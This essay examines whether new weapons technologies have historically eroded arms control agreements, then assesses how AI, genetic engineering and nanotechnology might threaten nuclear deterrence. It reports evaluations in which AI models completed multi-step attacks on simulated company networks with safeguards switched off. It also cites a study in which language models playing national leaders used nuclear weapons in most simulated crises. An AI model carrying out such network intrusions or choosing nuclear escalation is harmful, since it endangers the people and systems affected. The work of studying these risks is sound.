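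Casti would answer that the three technologies share the ability to replicate, but they would do so in very different ways. A virus multiplies inside its host. Anyone with the files can copy an AI program quickly, but the copy needs chips, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A measure that stopped one kind of copying might do nothing about the other, so replication is a weak basis for a common policy.

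Technologies do not have to be alike to be dangerous together. Railways, the telegraph and breech-loading rifles had little in common, but Prussia used all three to defeat Austria in 1866. Someone who studied only the rifle would have missed how quickly the army could assemble and receive orders. Similarly, AI might design a pathogen and an automated laboratory might make it, although neither could produce it alone.

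This reply makes the whole case depend on how much AI speeds up other research. If AI speeds it up a great deal, there is no obvious reason to stop at genetic engineering and nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list drones, missile defences and nuclear weapons, some of which could upset the military balance long before molecular manufacturing does. If AI speeds up other research only a little, genetic engineering and nanotechnology are largely unrelated problems, and a government would do better to deal with each separately.

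## What new weapons did to past agreements

If new weapons wear agreements down, the history of treaties should show it. But agreements often fail and new weapons are always appearing, so a failure soon after an invention proves little. It is fair to blame technology only if a new weapon did at least one of these things:

- It fell outside the agreement's terms, so that a state could build or use it without breaking its word.
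- It defeated the means of verification.
- It made breaking or leaving the agreement attractive when it had not been before.

Otherwise the failure counts as political, which here includes the pressures of war. Some failures had both causes. The test slightly overstates the role of technology, because negotiators sometimes leave a weapon out of an agreement on purpose, which is as much a political choice as a technical one.

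### From The Hague to the Second World War

In 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague and adopted declarations against gas shells, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, explosives dropped from balloons.

The gas declaration covered only projectiles. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call this a loophole that Germany exploited. The declaration's wording did allow the attack, but Germany had already fired thousands of shells filled with irritants, to little effect, and from 1916 both sides used lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. The loophole therefore explains the start of large-scale gas warfare better than its continuation.

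The balloon declaration is a clearer case of new technology weakening an agreement. It also covered similar new methods, so it applied to aircraft. France, Germany and Russia accepted it in 1899, when nobody could bomb well from the air. By the time delegates renewed it in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had begun to fly, and bombing from the air looked useful. The three countries did not join the renewed declaration.

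The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held British, American and Japanese battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. It set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building them until the London treaty of 1930 added one. The Washington treaty ended for political reasons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, because it wanted equality with Britain and the United States and was building an empire in China. The aircraft carrier, which later displaced the battleship, was not the cause, since the treaty limited carriers too and no carrier had yet sunk a battleship in 1934.

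Rules of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. A submarine has little room for survivors and is easy to sink on the surface, so obeying the rule could get its crew killed. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Radio and aircraft had made surfacing more dangerous by then, but Germany had abandoned similar restraint in 1917, when the danger was smaller. The rules failed more because of war than because of a new weapon. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto later predicted that promises about hydrogen bombs would fail in war too.

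### Nuclear limits from 1972 to 2019

The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was then replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which could carry three warheads each, so the same silos could launch 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union later put up to ten warheads on each of 308 heavy missiles.

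Putting several warheads on each missile also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can use one missile to destroy five, which carry fifty warheads in total.

SALT I did not cover the new weapon, although the negotiators had seen it coming. In 1970 each side had proposed restrictions that the other was bound to refuse. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil, while the Soviet one would have let the Soviet Union carry out flight tests that the United States had largely finished. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy on the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world with such missiles. SALT II set a ceiling on them in 1979, though the US Senate never approved it. The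 START treaty limited warheads directly in 1991, almost twenty years after SALT I.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited nationwide missile defences. Its negotiators expected new technology and agreed to discuss limits on any defence based on different physical principles, such as lasers. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of such systems in space. Congress resisted, and the Clinton administration later dropped the claim. The treaty survived the dispute, and the promised revolution in missile defence did not happen.

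The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not survive a more modest change in technology. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the United States thought it could build interceptors good enough to stop a few missiles from a small state. By then it no longer saw Russia as an enemy it had to reassure. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Both technology and politics contributed, since the spread of missiles had made leaving more attractive and Russia's weakness had made it easier. The interceptors have hit their targets in only about half of their tests, which suggests that a weapon can undermine a treaty without working very well.

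Explanations differ for why the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. In *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, Nelson (2022) attributes the treaty's collapse to disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and unmanned aircraft. Scharre and Lamberth attribute it to a multipolar world, one with several major military powers.

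The facts fit Scharre and Lamberth's explanation better. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but Russia denied that the missile had the banned range. Ground-launched cruise missiles were not new, since the treaty had eliminated an American one. Both countries also complained that the treaty did not apply to other countries, above all China, most of whose missiles fell within the banned ranges. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

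Nelson's argument is stronger for export controls, because technology can change faster than governments update the lists of sensitive goods these controls depend on. Governments have to agree on each addition, and in the meantime someone can email a design file for a weapon part to be printed abroad. She notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which nuclear exporters formed after India's first test in 1974, did not update its list for dual-use goods until the early 1990s.

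### New START and what has followed it

New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

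Technology had put some strain on New START. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons that he described as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. One of them, the Avangard, is a manoeuvring glider carried on a long-range missile that already counted toward New START's limits, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. A nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo fell outside the treaty, but Russia had few of either, if any, in service when the treaty lapsed.

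New START was not replaced, mostly for political reasons. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, says in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains that Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva also blames the American position. China's growing arsenal changes the military balance, but it consists mainly of familiar kinds of missiles and warheads.

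No numerical limits have replaced those in New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. Kommersant found in October that, for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States had no treaties limiting their arsenals, no tacit understandings and no talks on new ones. Some Cold War agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war remain. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still have an agreement to warn each other before certain missile launches. Russia and China have a similar agreement, but China and the United States do not.

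Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear weapons in the last of its four points. It repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev formula that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. It sets no limits or timetable and does not mention AI, although The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report of talks about AI in nuclear arsenals. A week later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026), that the three had not yet planned any separate consultations on nuclear risks.

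China is the hardest party to bring into an agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, and that China still expects both countries to make large cuts before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in his summit statement, but one omission is weak evidence that China's position has changed.

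Earlier talks broke down over other matters. According to the same article, the United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023 because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The closest precedent for the erosion argument involves genetic engineering. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and became one of the three governments that keep its official records. By the time the convention took effect in March 1975, Soviet leaders had approved a large secret expansion of the programme.

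Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped to persuade them by arguing that the new biology could produce weapons against which an enemy had no defence, and that the country was falling behind. In 1973, American researchers reported that they could cut DNA from one organism and make it work in another. In the same period, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. It did some of that work, but its main purpose was military.

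Biopreparat ran alongside older army laboratories and a separate programme against crops and livestock. Together they employed perhaps 60,000 people at their height in the 1980s. Scientists worked on bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and on viruses at Koltsovo, in Siberia. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime.

Researchers at Obolensk made plague and tularemia bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, although resistance sometimes made the germs less dangerous in other ways. They also added a gene to the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which made the immune systems of infected guinea pigs attack the animals' own nerves. In 1997 scientists there published an account of an engineered anthrax strain that killed vaccinated hamsters. But most of the agents the Soviet Union could have used in a war, including anthrax, smallpox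 and plague, involved little or no genetic engineering.

Outsiders had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the victims' whereabouts and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

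Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for Sverdlovsk that year and ordered the offensive work to stop. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on mutual visits, but these soon broke down, and foreign inspectors never saw the main military laboratories. The US State Department still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

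The convention covered genetically engineered weapons, because its terms apply to biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". It had no verification for the technology to defeat. Genetic engineering therefore meets only the last part of the test, by making cheating more attractive. Ovchinnikov and his allies used the promise of new weapons to win money and approval just as the Soviet Union was promising to comply with the convention.

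Several facts suggest that politics also drove the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union already had an offensive biological weapons programme, and it would probably have kept a smaller one without genetic engineering. Its officials told scientists that the Americans were secretly cheating too. The United States was ahead in the relevant science and had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the technology did not force anyone to break the treaty. New biology explains the size and direction of the Soviet programme better than it explains the decision to have one.

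The programme also did nothing to bring about the war that the erosion argument predicts, because for most of the programme's existence the other side did not know its scale. In the example of states A and B, A cannot attack early in response to a weapon it has not noticed. The secrecy also meant the weapons could not deter anyone.

### Agreements that new weapons did not break

The partial test ban of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Satellites later helped the ban by making such tests easier to detect. But it allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing than before. The ban was a success for public health but did little to limit the superpowers' arsenals.

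When the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, according to Scharre and Lamberth, but there are nine. Gas centrifuges have made cheating easier because they enrich uranium in smaller and less conspicuous plants than earlier methods. After Iraq's hidden programme was found in 1991, governments adopted a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, but new technology has not undone it.

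Before the Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed in 1993, Soviet chemists had developed a family of nerve agents, usually called Novichoks, to evade such controls. They made them partly from ingredients that were not on the negotiators' lists. The convention covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so the agents were illegal anyway. Members added the family to the lists after an attack with one of the agents in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining, but both are old weapons, and its government was fighting a war for survival.

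States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban permits "dazzlers", which blind someone temporarily, so armies kept most of the military benefit. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from this case that, because nobody can predict the details of a new technology, a ban agreed in advance is more likely to last if it is based on what a weapon is meant to do. The wording of the chemical and biological conventions, which describes a purpose, has held up better than that of the Hague declaration on gas shells, which described a delivery method and soon proved ineffective.

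### The ban on war itself

All of these are arms control agreements, and the evidence about peace agreements is different. Some 60 states eventually joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan broke it by invading Manchuria in 1931, and Italy by invading Ethiopia in 1935. Both wanted territory and attacked much weaker opponents, so neither needed a revolutionary weapon.

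Germany offers more support for the erosion argument. In November 1937 Hitler told his generals that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its new equipment would become obsolete and other countries would catch up in rearmament. This is the reasoning of a state that expects to decline. But Hitler had created the temporary lead himself to take land he already wanted, so technology affected his timetable more than his aims.

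The UN Charter has lasted much longer and is still in force, but states have repeatedly broken its ban on force. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No new weapon prompted these wars. It would also be very hard to invent a weapon that falls outside the ban, which covers force against other states by any means.

New weapons threaten the Charter mainly when one state attacks another to stop it from getting them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, the kind of mistaken preventive war that Bas and Coe's model allows. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a full-scale war with Iran followed in February 2026. These cases are the best evidence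 that fear of a weapon can undermine a peace agreement. But nuclear weapons were 80 years old by 2025 and would have been new only to Iran, so these wars are about the spread of a technology rather than its invention.

In *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, an introduction to the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, Haggag (2026) reports that armed conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025. He names the return of war between technologically advanced states and the weakening of American alliances as the main forces in great-power competition, and treats new technology as a complication. His account is closer to the political explanation than to the erosion argument, although he is describing the present and not testing a theory.

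### A survey of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth cast a much wider net. Their table has 44 rows, from Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. Adding up the rows produces this:

| Verdict | Rows |
|---|---|
| Successful, in some cases with qualifications | 17 |
| Generally successful, with some exceptions | 7 |
| Some success, or mixed | 4 |
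| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Collapsed in a multipolar world | 3 |
| Superseded by technology | 1 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 24 (59 percent) succeeded at least generally. Technology is explicitly blamed only once, in the case of an 1868 declaration against small exploding projectiles. Armies now use several kinds of ammunition that its wording forbids, but they have mostly kept to its purpose by not using bullets designed to explode inside a person.

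These totals support only weak conclusions. The table gives no rule for choosing cases, and its rows cover different numbers of agreements. Five agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, from SALT I to New START, share a single row marked successful, while the treaties on nuclear-free zones appear in two. The table rates the BWC as generally successful with some exceptions, but one exception was the largest biological weapons programme in history. The verdicts also describe outcomes more than causes. A "failed" label may leave out a change in technology, as the balloon ban's "short lived" label does.

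Their explanations are more valuable than the totals. They think states want to control a weapon when it seems horrible, destabilising or indiscriminate and offers little military advantage, and that military value matters most. Whether control works then depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether states can see what others are doing, and how many states have to take part. Complete bans have worked better than rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others, and rules of the second kind failed to control submarines and bombers. Complicated rules can still work in peacetime between two parties, as they did between the superpowers.

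They also find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. In war, soldiers hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War against people who could not retaliate, but not against armies that could. Arms control therefore relies on deterrence, so a new weapon that removes the fear of retaliation could undermine restraint even if every treaty stayed in force.

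### Counting the cases, and the agreements nobody signed

| Agreement | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas, 1899 | Germany used canisters, then both sides used shells | Both |
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Several great powers refused to renew it | Technology |
| Naval limits, 1922–1936 | Japan demanded equality and left | Politics |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Navies abandoned them in war | Politics |
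| Partial test ban, 1963 | Held | – |
| NPT, 1968 | Held, with one withdrawal | – |
| SALT I, 1972 | Warheads multiplied on permitted launchers | Technology |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | The United States left | Both |
| BWC, 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | Both |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Mutual accusations, then American withdrawal | Politics |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Held, with violations | – |
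| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Held | – |
| New START, 2010–2026 | Expired without a successor | Politics |
| *Peace agreements* | | |
| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | States broke it from 1931 | Politics |
| UN Charter, 1945 | In force, with repeated breaches | Mostly politics |

Of the 13 arms control agreements, two clearly support the erosion argument and three partly support it. The other eight support the view that politics decides the outcome, since four failed for political reasons and four held. Both peace agreements also support this view.

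This comparison probably makes agreements look sturdier than they are, because states choose what to sign. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may show only that governments promise what they would have done anyway. If states sign mostly when they expect to gain little from a weapon, the surviving treaties are weak evidence of how they would behave if a new weapon were valuable.

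Suppose that states could make 100 agreements, half on weapons of little value and half on very useful ones, and that 90 percent of the first group would last but only 30 percent of the second. If states signed all 100, 60 would last. But if they signed 40 on the weapons of little value and only 10 on the useful ones, 39 of the 50 would last, or 78 percent. An observer who saw only the signed agreements would overestimate how often agreements last, especially for a technology that promised a decisive advantage. Gray's paradox is a similar argument about hostile states, though this version can be tested by looking at how much the signatories gave up.

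Parties to the blinding laser and partial test bans gave up little. Naval limits, SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the BWC, the INF Treaty and New START were harder cases because they restricted weapons that at least one party badly wanted. Technology was the main cause of trouble in one of these six and a partial cause in two, while politics explains the other three. The argument that new technology erodes agreements therefore fits the hard cases somewhat better than the full list, where technology played a part in five of thirteen. But six cases are very few, and treating the multiple warheads of SALT I as a political choice would remove most of the difference.

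The choice of what to sign can also bias the record the other way. Governments put the most effort into negotiating about weapons that frighten them, so the superpowers spent decades on nuclear missiles and hardly discussed rifles. An agreement on missiles is more likely to fail than one on an obscure weapon, and the cause may be the rivalry more than technology. But no list of treaties can include agreements that a new weapon prevented from the start. The Baruch Plan is the best-known example, and if Craig is right about why it failed, the atomic bomb's most damaging effect on arms control is missing from the table.

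## What the three technologies can do to the military balance today

When the Baruch Plan failed, everybody knew what an atomic bomb could do, because two of them had destroyed cities the year before. AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology have had no such demonstration. Researchers have shown some of the feared effects in tests, calculated others, and only imagined the rest. A technology could upset the peace between nuclear powers only if it threatened their second-strike forces, which deter an attack because they could survive it and be used to retaliate, or if governments believed it soon would.

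### AI: finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly because an enemy cannot find them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that an attacker must also track them long enough for a weapon to arrive. Machine learning might help with both tasks by sifting through more sensor data than human analysts could.

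Tracking is the harder task. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 22 kilometres during the 33-minute flight of an intercontinental missile. An hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. After ten hours, that area grows to about 31,000 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to watch every launcher and submarine at the same time, almost continuously.

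*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival in the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would follow any submarine they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived the attack. This would cost far too much today, so the argument depends on AI doing most of the engineering and cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold.

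His own figures make a tenfold cut in costs look ambitious. He finds in the accounts of two American rocket companies that 31 to 51 percent of spending goes on making and launching the product, including materials and physical work. Even if AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the remaining costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. His missile defence example assumes an even larger cut, with the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000.

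Physics may be a bigger obstacle to detecting submarines than money. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) writes that a navy can use much of the same technology to protect its own submarines, and he expects protection to improve faster than the threat.

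Others disagree. Stupples, an electronic warfare specialist at City St George's, University of London, writes that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". A Chinese team has developed an AI system for hunting submarines and, according to DW, hopes that later versions will work with swarms of drones, surface ships and underwater robots. But nobody has publicly shown that they can follow a modern missile submarine across an ocean, although a navy that could would probably keep it secret.

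The strongest challenge to Sanchez is that AI might speed up the research itself. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now. By 2040, sensors would be as good as otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines planned by the United States would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

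This example is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues offer no evidence that a tenfold acceleration will happen. Much of the work is building instruments and testing them at sea. As with automated factories, the work that AI cannot shorten limits the overall gain. If that work now takes 30 percent of the time, progress could be at most 3.3 times as fast. But even a threefold gain would fit about 30 years of progress into a decade, and navies replace submarines slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine runs from 2020 to 2031, and that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take ten years.

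Mobile launchers are probably in more danger than submarines, since radar and cameras work much better through air than through water. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them, and both sides used AI to help choose targets. This went on for months, so the Americans evidently did not find all the weapons quickly. They also had drones circling over Iran, and Russian or Chinese air defences would make that very difficult.

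The danger also differs from one nuclear power to another. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine at sea, it would have a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines of a large navy. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and usually has only one or two on patrol. If only one were at sea, the attacker's chance would be 90 percent. Sensors might therefore threaten a smaller deterrent even if they left the American and Russian ones intact.

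### AI: attacking command systems

A country's weapons might survive an attack that kills the people who would order retaliation. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that travel part of an orbit to reach their targets, says an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces is extremely difficult to imagine. It describes an attack that killed the president and other leaders as a greater concern. The United States prepares for this with aircraft from which leaders can keep working and procedures for ordering a launch before enemy warheads land. AI might also prevent retaliation by breaking into the computer networks that carry warnings and orders.

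The best public evidence of what AI can do to computer networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get in attacking them without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had done better and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower".

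AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", imitates a company with much stronger security and has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

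| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
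| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Luck cannot easily explain the result, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

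The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

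A separate test supports his caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In tests of avoiding detection it scored 52 percent, barely more than its predecessor's 51. OpenAI nevertheless rates Astra as Critical, its level for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The three assessments are easier to reconcile because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a company that is well protected by commercial standards can still be much easier to attack than a missile force.

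Nuclear command systems are harder targets than Zero Energy because armed forces keep many of them off the internet and have several independent ways to send an order. But these systems increasingly rely on software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says 41 of 46 American nuclear weapons and related systems will get new or improved digital components. Defenders will have more to check, though a new component does not necessarily give an outsider a way in.

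To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block every route by which an order could arrive, and some routes do not use a network. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe, which a cyberattack cannot alter. The letter tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

Pimpale also doubts that anyone could simply take over a rival's warning system. He thinks AI might find enough flaws to delay the system or make officials distrust it, which may be dangerous even without a takeover. A government that discovered an intruder in its warning network during a crisis could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

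An advantage in cyberattack may not last long, however. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far on The Last Ones as an Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. This makes a lasting monopoly on such attacks less likely, but also gives more people the means to interfere with a nuclear power's networks.

### AI: hastening decisions

AI could make war more likely by giving leaders less time to think, even if it left second-strike forces intact. The AI Frontiers article argues that hypersonic glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard are already reducing that time. They are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, an ability the article attributes partly to AI. It estimates that they cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

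This estimate fits a country that relies on ground radar, which cannot detect a low-flying glider until late. It fits the United States less well because American satellites can detect the rocket that launches the glider. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* estimates that they need about one minute to detect the rocket's hot exhaust and transmit the data. The satellites would not show where the glider was going, so officials might still have less useful warning. AI's contribution to this problem is also uncertain, because missiles steered themselves long before modern machine learning.

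AI is more clearly speeding up conventional war. In the first four weeks of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about 360 a day. Horowitz and colleagues worry that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. A commander might attack radars and communications that an opponent also uses for its nuclear forces, before anyone had worked out how the opponent would interpret the attack.

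They also fear automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. An officer who had seen a warning system be right a thousand times might find it harder to doubt, especially if nobody could explain how it reached its conclusion.

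*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, tested how language models would behave if they made the decisions in a nuclear crisis. Models from different companies played the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. According to AI Frontiers, they used nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. The opponent backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear actions with observable results. Threats worked mainly when the side making them had already shown that it would act.

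These results are less alarming because there is little sign that governments plan to let such models decide. The games also involved no real losses. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and a study of more than 9,000 AI requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. The AI Frontiers article also argues that leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives.

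The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear launch process because its leaders feared a sudden attack on Moscow. Its Perimeter system could let officers in a bunker order a launch if the leadership had been killed. Horowitz and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, in which the states least sure of their second-strike forces accept the riskiest automation. A government that thinks its submarines are becoming easier to find may therefore speed up its launch procedures.

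Such a government could be wrong about its submarines. Pimpale suggests that even before a rival had built any of the systems he describes, states might enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning. A mistaken forecast can therefore do damage, and confidently predicting transparent oceans may itself carry some risk.

AI can also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues think well-designed automation could process warnings faster, make accidents rarer and transmit orders more reliably. A president who learned in two minutes what now takes ten would have eight more minutes to decide. No one can yet say whether the overall effect on decisions will be good or bad, because it depends on choices that governments have not made or have not disclosed.

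### Genetic engineering: how much AI helps

Genetic engineering can improve a biological weapon. Soviet scientists made germs that resisted antibiotics in the 1980s. The newer concern is that AI could design better agents or supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used an AI model to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked. The viruses were harmless to people, and experts chose the designs and did the laboratory work.

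AI models already do very well on written tests of biology. NTI reports that in April 2025 an AI model outperformed 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the same test. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's finding that some systems surpass researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. AISI also thinks these systems are bringing more advanced laboratory skills within reach of laypeople.

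People who know what to do in a laboratory may still fail to do it, so the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Some had access to AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

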